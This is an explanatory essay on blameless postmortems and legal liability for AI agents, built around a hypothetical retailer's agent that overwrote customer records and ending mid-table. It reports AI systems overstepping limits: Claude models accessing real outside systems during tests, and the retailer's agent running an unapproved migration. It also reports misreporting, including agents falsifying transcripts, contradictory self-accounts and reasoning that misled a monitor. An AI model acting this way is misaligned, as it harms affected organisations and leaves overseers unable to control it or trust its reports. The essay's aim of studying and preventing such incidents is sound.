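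Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, and the number of reports grew from about 400 a month in its early years to more than 7,000 a month by the late 2010s. Air traffic grew too, and electronic forms made reporting easier, but neither seems enough to explain the whole increase. The waiver also gives pilots a selfish reason to report, as intended.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found the same effect by accident. In research published in 1996, she expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. Across eight hospital units, the detected rate ranged from about 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, and the better-led units tended to have higher rates. Edmondson suspected that their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by openness, and this ranking closely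 matched the order of their detected error rates. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers eight units, but the blind ranking makes it hard to dismiss.

Besides fear, being busy and taking pride in coping can keep people quiet. In a later study, Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and found both at work. When something went wrong, such as missing supplies or equipment, the nurses worked around it more than nine times in ten and didn't raise the underlying problem. A retailer that promised not to punish anyone but gave its engineers no time to write up problems would probably still hear very little about its agent.

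None of this evidence shows that protection reduces accidents. NASA warns that the number of ASRS reports about a problem can't be used to tell how common it is. Airliners crash far less often than they did in 1976, but engines and simulators have also improved, and planes now have better systems that warn pilots about terrain. A company that sees more reports after promising a blameless review may be having more incidents, fewer, or the same number. The retailer should measure harm separately, such as by counting hours of outage and damaged records, and shouldn't punish the first team whose reports go up.

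### Does blameless mean unaccountable?

Allspaw argued that engineers at Etsy were still accountable under a blameless process, because they had to give a full account of their decisions and help prevent a repeat. The word "blameless" may still suggest to a customer whose refund never arrived that nobody will answer for it. But many disciplinary processes require less of the people involved. An employee can accept a warning in silence, and the company then learns nothing about the credential.

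This is only part of accountability by Bovens's definition, because the reviewers give up the power to impose consequences. The retailer therefore needs a second forum, such as its executive committee, which can read the finished postmortem, decide whether the head of support operations should keep the agent, and cut the agent's budget if she doesn't complete the actions assigned to her. She can fairly face consequences for failing to fix a known danger, even if nobody punishes her for missing it the first time. A different group should decide how far a company may discipline the employee who ran the agent.

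That criticism applies more to badly written postmortems. "Permissions were too broad" doesn't identify anyone, and it protects the managers who approved the permissions at least as much as the engineer who used them. A blameless review can still identify every decision and the role that made it. For example, it can state that "the data owner approved write access after seeing a test that used 50 records." Investigators can then examine that decision, which is more useful than asking whether the data owner is careless.

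### Anthropic's changing explanation

Blameless reviews rely on people explaining their actions honestly when it is safe to do so. An agent has no job to lose, but its explanations can still be unreliable, as the Replit and PocketOS "confessions" showed. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when it investigated its own models and changed its mind about the cause.

The incidents happened while the company was testing Claude models' hacking skills on simulated networks built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. In some runs, the models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

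Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, had found three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The search covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

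At that point Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An aligned model acts as its developers intend, including when it meets an obstacle. By Anthropic's account, the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because their instructions said there was no internet. The company attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and planned the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

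That was a fair account of one contributing condition. Neither company knew about the open connection, and either could have found it by checking the network or reading the records more thoroughly. Irregular was right to begin its own investigation, because a review by one company could easily find only the other's mistake. The retailer has the same problem between its own teams. The platform team may have assumed that the database would reject an unreviewed migration, while the database team may have assumed that the agent would never send one.

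By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one. The models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which it withdrew its earlier reading and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

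The first search had also been incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant records missed a set of them. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

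So the prospect of outside review improved the investigation before METR published anything. A Claude model did most of the reading, which is a little uncomfortable, although people could not have read that much.

### What the agent's own account is worth

Anthropic used four methods for the September analysis, and they are a useful guide to what any company could try on its own agent.

| Method | What the investigators did | One result | Main weakness |
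|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Followed what the model wrote before each action | Claude Mythos 5 usually called its surroundings simulated | Models don't write down everything that affects a choice |
| Follow-up questions | Paused a copy of the run and asked the model about it | Claude Opus 4.7 gave opposite answers about its permission | The wording changes the answer |
| Edited reruns | Changed what the model had just seen and let it continue | Signs that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did | An edited rerun isn't the original situation |
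| Interpretability | Translated activity inside the model into words | Weak signs that Mythos 5 sounded surer than it was | The tools can invent explanations |

The follow-up questions give the clearest reason not to rely on an agent's confession. Investigators asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access a real company's system, and in 75% of samples it said yes. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had none. A manager who asked only the first question would conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake about its permission, while one who asked the follow-up would get an admission of guilt. The same model gave both answers about the same run, so neither is good evidence of what led to the action.

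Mythos 5's written reasoning was misleading in another way. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but something about the long run led it to read them differently. The investigators found no evidence that it was knowingly dishonest.

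This reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, and about half when the investigators left only the actions and their results. A human reviewer could make the same error, so whoever reviews the retailer's refund run should work out what the agent did from the database and code logs before reading its explanation.

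Reruns are also imperfect evidence, because the same model can act differently in the same situation. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the newest of the three models, which stopped once it realised its target was real. When investigators later reran that model from the same point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome had probably been lucky. A single rerun of the refund ticket could mislead the retailer in the same way, since an agent that behaves well once may still run the migration the next time.

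Investigators learn more from a rerun when they repeat it many times and change one thing. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A company that relies on a rule given at the start of a long run therefore has good reason to enforce that rule outside the model as well.

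### Which explanation was right?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. One partner had built all four tests, and Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. The fourth incident also supports this reading. The model had made its own task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to stop failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to stop seven more times before the run ended.

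But the open connection can't explain why some models behaved much worse than others. When Anthropic ran several models through a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The absolute rates may be too high, because the system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but it did this to every model. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a case where the UK's AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration wasn't to blame. Anthropic considered its conduct there severe, according to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

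Both readings are therefore partly right, but the September one is better because it includes the July one. It is also somewhat more believable because it is less flattering to a company that sells the models.

When an agent does something bad, investigators should test several explanations, including mundane ones, rather than always suspect the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists alarming behaviour that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one case, after somebody planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in its web search results, Claude Opus 4.5 made up results. This looked like deception on the company's behalf, but the model had apparently taken the planted text for an attack, and its training had taught it to respond to attacks that way.

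Anthropic's mistake in July was being too confident about the cause, not publishing early. Its first report came out a week after the search began, which is about the pace Google recommends, and it gave the affected organisations and other laboratories something to act on. A first postmortem can state what happened, list the possible explanations and give a date for the next version.

### The part of the record that vendors hold

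Some causes of an incident lie in how the model was trained, which a deployer can't learn from its own logs. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. Staff found the version without these exercises more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so the company released it. Anthropic now says that decision was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

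According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has proposed that outside investigators establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether its training had encouraged the behaviour. METR says they would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the same models, and a way to search the training data.

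METR's inquiry at OpenAI fell somewhat short of that. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was based on six days that three researchers spent at the company. OpenAI chose which dates were in scope and could redact anything that wasn't public, although it twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined. An agent's transcript may therefore not be reliable as the official record, so the retailer should keep its logs somewhere the agent can't write to.

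METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgement calls. Aviation makes the same bargain when investigators go easy on people so that they keep talking. But aviation also has accident investigators with legal powers who don't need the airline's invitation, while METR has to be invited by the company.

METR signed an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates showed no findings from this inquiry, but the list is incomplete, since it omits METR's August report on OpenAI. Such agreements can keep important evidence out of published reports. In a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration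 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

The retailer has far less leverage than METR, but it can still ask its vendor for the full transcript of the run, the exact model version and any instructions the vendor added. It can also ask whether other customers have seen the same behaviour. It should ask on the first day, because the vendor may delete old records or replace the model, and then nobody can repeat the run.

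### A postmortem for the refund bug

Someone with authority over support, engineering and data should convene the review. At the retailer, this is the chief operating officer. The head of support operations shouldn't convene it, because the review will examine her decision to use the agent, and neither should anyone who approved the agent's access. The chief operating officer picks one engineer from an uninvolved team, say warehouse software, to be responsible for the review document. Everyone who took part in the incident contributes to it, including the support engineer, and the vendor answers written questions.

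Suppose that the review establishes the following, with some invented details added to the facts so far.

**Summary.** At 14:09 the support agent ran a database migration it had written. The migration overwrote 40,000 customer records and took the shop offline for nine hours, at a cost of $600,000.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The support engineer asks the agent to fix a refund bug, and it reads the ticket |
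| 14:06 | The agent changes the refund code |
| 14:09 | The agent sends a migration to the production database |
| 14:17 | Failed payments set off an alert, and the on-call engineer starts to investigate |
| 14:41 | The on-call engineer ends the agent's run, but the migration continues |
| 15:20 | The database administrator halts the migration and revokes the credential |
| 23:10 | The database team finishes restoring the records from a backup |

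**Contributing conditions.**

- The owners of ticketing, code and data each approved one permission. Nobody reviewed the three together.
- The release system stops unreviewed code, but the agent could send a migration straight to the database.
- The platform team had tested the agent on a copy of the data, where migrations did no harm. Its instructions for production were the same.
- Ending the run didn't halt commands that the database had already received.
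- The database team had never practised restoring this table, which accounts for most of the nine hours.

The support engineer asked for a refund fix, didn't mention the database, and had no chance to see the migration before it ran.

The reviewers still don't know why the agent chose a migration, and they have asked the vendor. According to the agent, the old records "required" one, but a payments developer found a fix that didn't need it. In 20 reruns on a copy of the data, the agent ran a migration 13 times. With an added instruction not to alter the database, it did so twice. The instruction helps, but the retailer can't rely on it alone.

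| Action | Owner | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's write access to customer records | Data owner for customer records | Day 1 | A test write fails |
| Ask the vendor to preserve and supply its record of the run | Head of support operations | Day 1 | The transcript and model version arrive |
| Review all the agent's permissions together | Head of support operations | Day 7 | She signs a list, or the agent stays off |
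| Make the database reject migrations without a release approval | Service owner for payments | Day 14 | An unapproved migration fails in a test |
| Build a switch that suspends the agent and halts its pending commands | Head of the platform team | Day 21 | The on-call engineer uses it in a drill |
| Practise restoring the customer table | Database team lead | Day 30 | A restore takes less than an hour |
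| Revise the findings after the vendor replies, and report on unfinished actions | Owner of the postmortem | Day 45 | The executive committee receives both |

A real document would give people's names as well as their roles. The actions don't include telling the support engineer to be more careful. The engineer could have watched the run more closely, but the agent sent the migration only seven minutes after the request, and the next engineer would have just as little time to notice anything.

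Two of the actions resemble changes Anthropic made after its own incidents. It now asks its testing partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to state limits as instructions rather than facts. If somebody has left the connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. For the same reason, the retailer could tell its agent "do not alter the production database", and then test that the agent is unable to alter it.

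### Deadlines that don't wait for the postmortem

A careful postmortem takes about a week, and some legal deadlines are shorter. If the retailer has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the accidental loss or alteration of personal data as a breach, even if nobody stole anything. The retailer must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the customers. A vendor that handles the data on the retailer's behalf must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay.

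The 72 hours would probably start on the afternoon of the outage, when the database administrator saw what the migration had done. The retailer can send what it knows and add the rest later, so it has no reason to wait until it finds the cause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, but the retailer should plan for 72 hours until such a change takes effect.

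The EU's AI Act has separate deadlines for serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

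These duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that handles refund tickets is probably not high-risk, so the duties would not cover the refund bug even then. That could change if the retailer also used the agent to screen job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

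The US has also focused on developers so far. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website, a White House task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an official is now designing a disclosure process and that three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. These efforts don't seem aimed at a retailer that only uses an agent.

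The retailer's data protection officer should file the GDPR notice, and the owner of the postmortem should check it before it goes out. The notice has to describe what happened to the records, how many people were affected and what the retailer is doing about it. The retailer will know all of that on the third day, but not why the agent chose a migration. If the notice says "user error" and the postmortem later finds five other conditions, the retailer will have to send the regulator a correction, and the support engineer will have been officially blamed for a week.

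## Who is liable when an agent harms someone outside the company?

Telling a regulator about the refund bug doesn't compensate anyone. Suppose three people outside the retailer want money. One customer is still waiting for an $80 refund. Another had uploaded family photographs for a printed album that morning, after the last backup, and the migration destroyed them. She had deleted her own copies, and a specialist would charge $2,000 to retrieve them from an old phone. The third, a café owner who has never dealt with the retailer, lost $5,000 in sales because his caterer couldn't order supplies during the outage.

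People harmed by an agent can't sue it, because an AI system is not a legal person in England, the United States or the European Union. It can't owe a legal duty or pay damages. The people harmed have to find a person or company that is legally liable, and they bear the loss if there isn't one. The same rule also stops a company from shifting its liability onto the agent.

In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline liable for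 negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

American lawyers often cite the case, although it binds no US court. It is also easier than the refund bug, because Moffatt relied on information the airline gave customers on its own website, while nobody outside the retailer relied on anything its agent wrote.

Legislators could change the rule. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, has raised the idea of granting some AI systems legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. But unless an agent also had money or insurance, it couldn't compensate victims who sued it.

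### England and Wales

The most detailed guide to English law on this question comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts under Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge. In July 2026 it published a 130-page legal statement on unintended harm from AI. The statement is best read as a forecast by well-placed lawyers, because it isn't binding and courts don't yet appear to have applied negligence law to an AI failure, as the Law Gazette reported.

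Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer was careful. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system isn't a person who can commit a wrong. An employer can still be liable when an employee uses AI negligently, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

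This gives the photograph customer's lawyer a reason to portray somebody at the retailer as careless, and the support engineer is the easiest person to find. It would be more plausible to blame the people who approved the agent's access. She could also claim that the retailer itself ran an unsafe system, without blaming any particular employee.

Some organisations owe a "non-delegable duty", which means they remain responsible for protecting someone even if they give the work to others. Hospitals owe one to patients, and employers owe one to their staff. After consulting on a draft, the taskforce added this subject and concluded that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm its AI causes, even if it wasn't negligent in using it (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains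 that a hospital trust would have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool, but could then claim a contribution from the developer. A retailer probably has no such duty to protect its customers' photographs.

Most claims from people without a contract will therefore depend on negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused a foreseeable loss as a result. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that the taskforce expects developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable, because they can't easily foresee every use. The vendor of a support agent is therefore more likely to be liable than the developer of the general-purpose model it runs on.

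A vendor may also take on a duty by sending out updates that address known dangers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* suggests that few vendors will be tempted to stop updating their products to avoid this duty, because stopping could breach a duty they owed anyway and more customers would suffer losses.

The taskforce distinguishes between misuse of AI and its autonomous acts. A knife manufacturer isn't usually liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's decision breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the injury. By contrast, the taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually don't break that chain (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). It considers the developer, the deployer or both "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI developer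 liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

The answer depends largely on what "of the kind" means. The retailer could argue that nobody foresaw this migration. A customer would reply that anyone could foresee an agent damaging records it can write to, especially after the incidents at Replit and PocketOS. The customer has the better argument, because the retailer didn't need to predict the exact command to see the danger.

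Proving what would have happened otherwise may be harder. English courts normally ask whether the loss would have occurred "but for" the defendant's failure, which is difficult to answer if nobody knows why the agent acted. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce suggests that experts could rerun the system with different inputs or guardrails, and that courts could draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records.

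The retailer's postmortem would help the customer. Its reruns suggest that an instruction not to alter the database would have prevented most of the migrations. Twenty runs is a small sample, but a claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely to be true than not.

Chains of several AI systems are the least settled area. Teams of agents bring risks that single agents don't, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Suppose the support agent had passed the migration to another vendor's database agent, and each had worked as designed. At least three questions would be open:

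- Does either vendor owe a duty to guard against a combination that it never tested?
- How can a customer prove which system caused the loss?
- Who pays if the combination was dangerous but nobody was careless?

English law partly answers the question of proof. When several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one harm, a claimant may only need to show that a party's breach "materially contributed" to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason why courts couldn't apply this to AI. But the rule doesn't help if nobody breached a duty. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the law further. This is hard to reconcile with its view that such liability is highly likely, and the difference probably depends on how surprising an agent's acts can be before they count as unforeseeable.

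If no one was negligent, the victim usually bears the loss. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products regardless of fault, but it probably does not cover AI supplied purely as software. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit.

Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, concluded that the law of England and Wales doesn't protect people enough from advanced AI assistants. This contradicts the taskforce less than it seems to, because the taskforce set out what the law is, and English law can be clear and still leave a victim without a remedy.

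### The United States

In the US, state courts decide most of these claims, and negligence is again the usual basis. An essay in Noema argues that developers are liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. This could protect a developer whose engineers knew that the standard precautions probably wouldn't work. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes other grounds for liability, including strict liability for defective products and for abnormally dangerous activities. It also suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' liability for what their employees do to cover AI agents, which the English taskforce rules out.

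Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The retailer couldn't escape liability by saying that its agent chose to run the migration, but it could still say that nobody could have foreseen the choice, which is close to the same argument. A customer still has to prove that the retailer did something wrong.

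Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson said when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson accused companies of describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability, and saw no need for new laws yet. Within a week, the press reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over recent security incidents.

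Ferguson is right that a company shouldn't escape liability by calling its software a colleague. But in his example, the tool does what someone told it to do. The support engineer's case is harder because the engineer told the agent to fix refunds, and it overwrote customer records.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Keeping such logs is good advice, but Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in calling it a de facto federal standard, since it is based on a conference remark rather than a rule.

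That autumn, Congress and the White House disagreed about agents that nobody had instructed to do harm. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking law covers people who access a computer intentionally, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September that this makes hacking laws poorly suited to agents. If an agent breaks into a supplier's systems while trying to finish an ordinary task, its developer and deployer may both lack the necessary intent.

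Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a wider gap, in which an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

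A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It also covers operators of agents, and liability could be criminal as well as civil (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

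The Hawley-Murphy bill would remove the need to prove that a company meant to hack anyone, but a developer that set reasonable limits could still avoid liability. Trahan's draft would cover that case too, but it would make careful developers pay. Neither proposal matters much to the retailer's customers, because their losses didn't come from hacking.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

American juries often decide what share of the fault belongs to each party, but they can't assign any to the AI. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *No One to Blame*, tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise assign to the AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 199 US residents with at least a bachelor's degree through the online research platform Prolific.

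Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all involving accidental harm and a $100,000 loss. The cases concerned a scammer's use of a cloned voice, a diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. In every case, the possible culprits were the victim, the company that built and ran the AI, the user who instructed it, and the AI itself. The study calls the company the "deployer", but in the refund bug the vendor fills that role and the retailer is the user.

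The data case resembles the refund bug. Two neighbouring businesses shared a server. One owner asked an AI system to fix his restaurant's slow website, and it freed up space by deleting old files without asking. Most of them belonged to the other business, whose owner had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party was at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm wouldn't have happened otherwise, and someone could have foreseen it. They then divided 100% of the fault among the four parties. Next, the researchers told them that the AI wasn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

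In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They blamed it in 37% of judgements about the deleted data, but only 10% of those about the diet plan. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so believing that machines think or feel doesn't seem to explain the result.

One participant gave the victim of the manuscript leak 10% of the fault, the vendor 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second round, with the AI out of the case, the participant gave the victim 25%, the vendor 30% and the user 45%. The vendor's share would have risen to 55% if it had taken over the AI's share, but it fell by 10 percentage points. Under the rule that a victim's own fault reduces the award, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

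The researchers called this "blame leakage" and measured it in two ways. The first assumes that the vendor should take the AI's whole share. The second assumes only that the three remaining parties' shares of fault should stay in the same proportions to one another as before.

| Who received more than their expected share | If the vendor should take it all (97 judgements) | If proportions should stay the same (95 judgements) |
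|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias than the 73% figure, which depends on accepting that a vendor should answer for everything its AI does. That is part of what people disagree about. The study also had no comparison group that judged the cases twice with the AI still available, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. Participants did not hear lawyers or deliberate with other jurors. Still, someone has to take on the AI's share, and it is worrying that some of it went to victims.

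In a third round, the researchers tested whether people change their findings when they know the financial consequences. In some states, victims recover nothing if they bear any fault, and in others they recover nothing if they bear half of it. Under "joint and several liability", a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, even one only slightly at fault. Participants learned one such rule or a pair of more gradual ones, and saw a live calculation of who would pay.

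Findings moved across a legal threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements under the stricter rules, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Averaged over all four rules, the final findings favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more often (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

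Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help a victim if the jury blamed a user with no money, because the vendor would have to cover the user's share. It wouldn't help if the jury blamed the victim instead, and a jury could easily decide that the photograph customer should have kept copies. In the data case, participants gave the owner who hadn't made backups an average of 41% of the fault after the AI was excluded.

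### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than English law by treating software, including AI, as a product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. If technical difficulties make this excessively hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

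The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by that date, and customers will sue under the national versions. These can differ on, for example, whether a producer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The retailer bought its agent before that date, so the older rules would probably apply unless the vendor later changed the product substantially.

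The directive also protects only individuals, not companies. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but not lost sales. It applies mainly to manufacturers, so a company that only uses an agent isn't liable under it, though one that substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control could be.

The AI Act puts duties on deployers but gives victims no general right to compensation. A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties, like those for reporting serious incidents, have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, and they probably won't cover a refund agent either. Some transparency duties, including one to disclose deepfakes, have applied since August 2026 but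 have little to do with refunds.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend mostly on each country's law.

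The GDPR is the main exception. Anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation, and the company must prove it was not responsible. Because the GDPR requires appropriate protection against accidental loss of personal data, it fits the refund bug better than either AI law.

### Employee, product or animal?

Many proposals for reform start by comparing an agent to something the law already covers. The comparison they choose affects who pays and whether the victim has to prove that someone was careless.

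Under the *employee* analogy, a company would be liable for an agent's wrongs as it is for its employees'. Nguyen and colleagues argue that otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing a worker with software. If a human clerk had carelessly overwritten the photographs, the retailer would have been liable, so it seems unfair for the customer to lose that protection because an agent did it instead. The main objection is that an employer is liable for a wrong its employee committed, and an agent can't commit a wrong. Courts could answer this by asking whether the same act would have been negligent if a person had done it. They would also have to decide who counts as the employer. The study treats the vendor as the employer, but the retailer fits the role better because it gave the agent its task and its access.

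Under the *product* analogy, the producer pays for harm caused by defects. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. An agent vendor can do the same. The main objection is that it is hard to say when an agent is defective. An agent that ran the migration in 13 of 20 attempts may be defective, or it may be a reasonable product that somebody connected to the wrong database. The analogy fits harm caused by bad default settings better than harm caused by bad permissions.

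The *animal* analogy makes the keeper responsible. An owner is generally liable, even without negligence, for harm done by a wild animal or by a pet the owner knew to be dangerous. The analogy fits agents because they, like animals, can act unpredictably and can't pay damages. But a vendor can change the behaviour of all its deployed agents overnight, which a breeder can't do with dogs it has sold. Putting all the liability on the deployer would therefore overlook the company with the most control over the model. The rule about known dangers could also excuse the first deployer whose agent causes unexpected harm.

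The employee analogy is the best of these for deciding the retailer's liability, because the retailer chose the work and benefited from it. The product analogy suits the vendor's liability. Legislators could adopt both and let the two companies divide the cost by contract or in a later lawsuit, without making the customer wait for compensation.

### What the three people could recover

| | England and Wales | United States | European Union |
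|---|---|---|---|
| $80 refund | Contract with the retailer | Contract, or a card dispute | Contract with the retailer |
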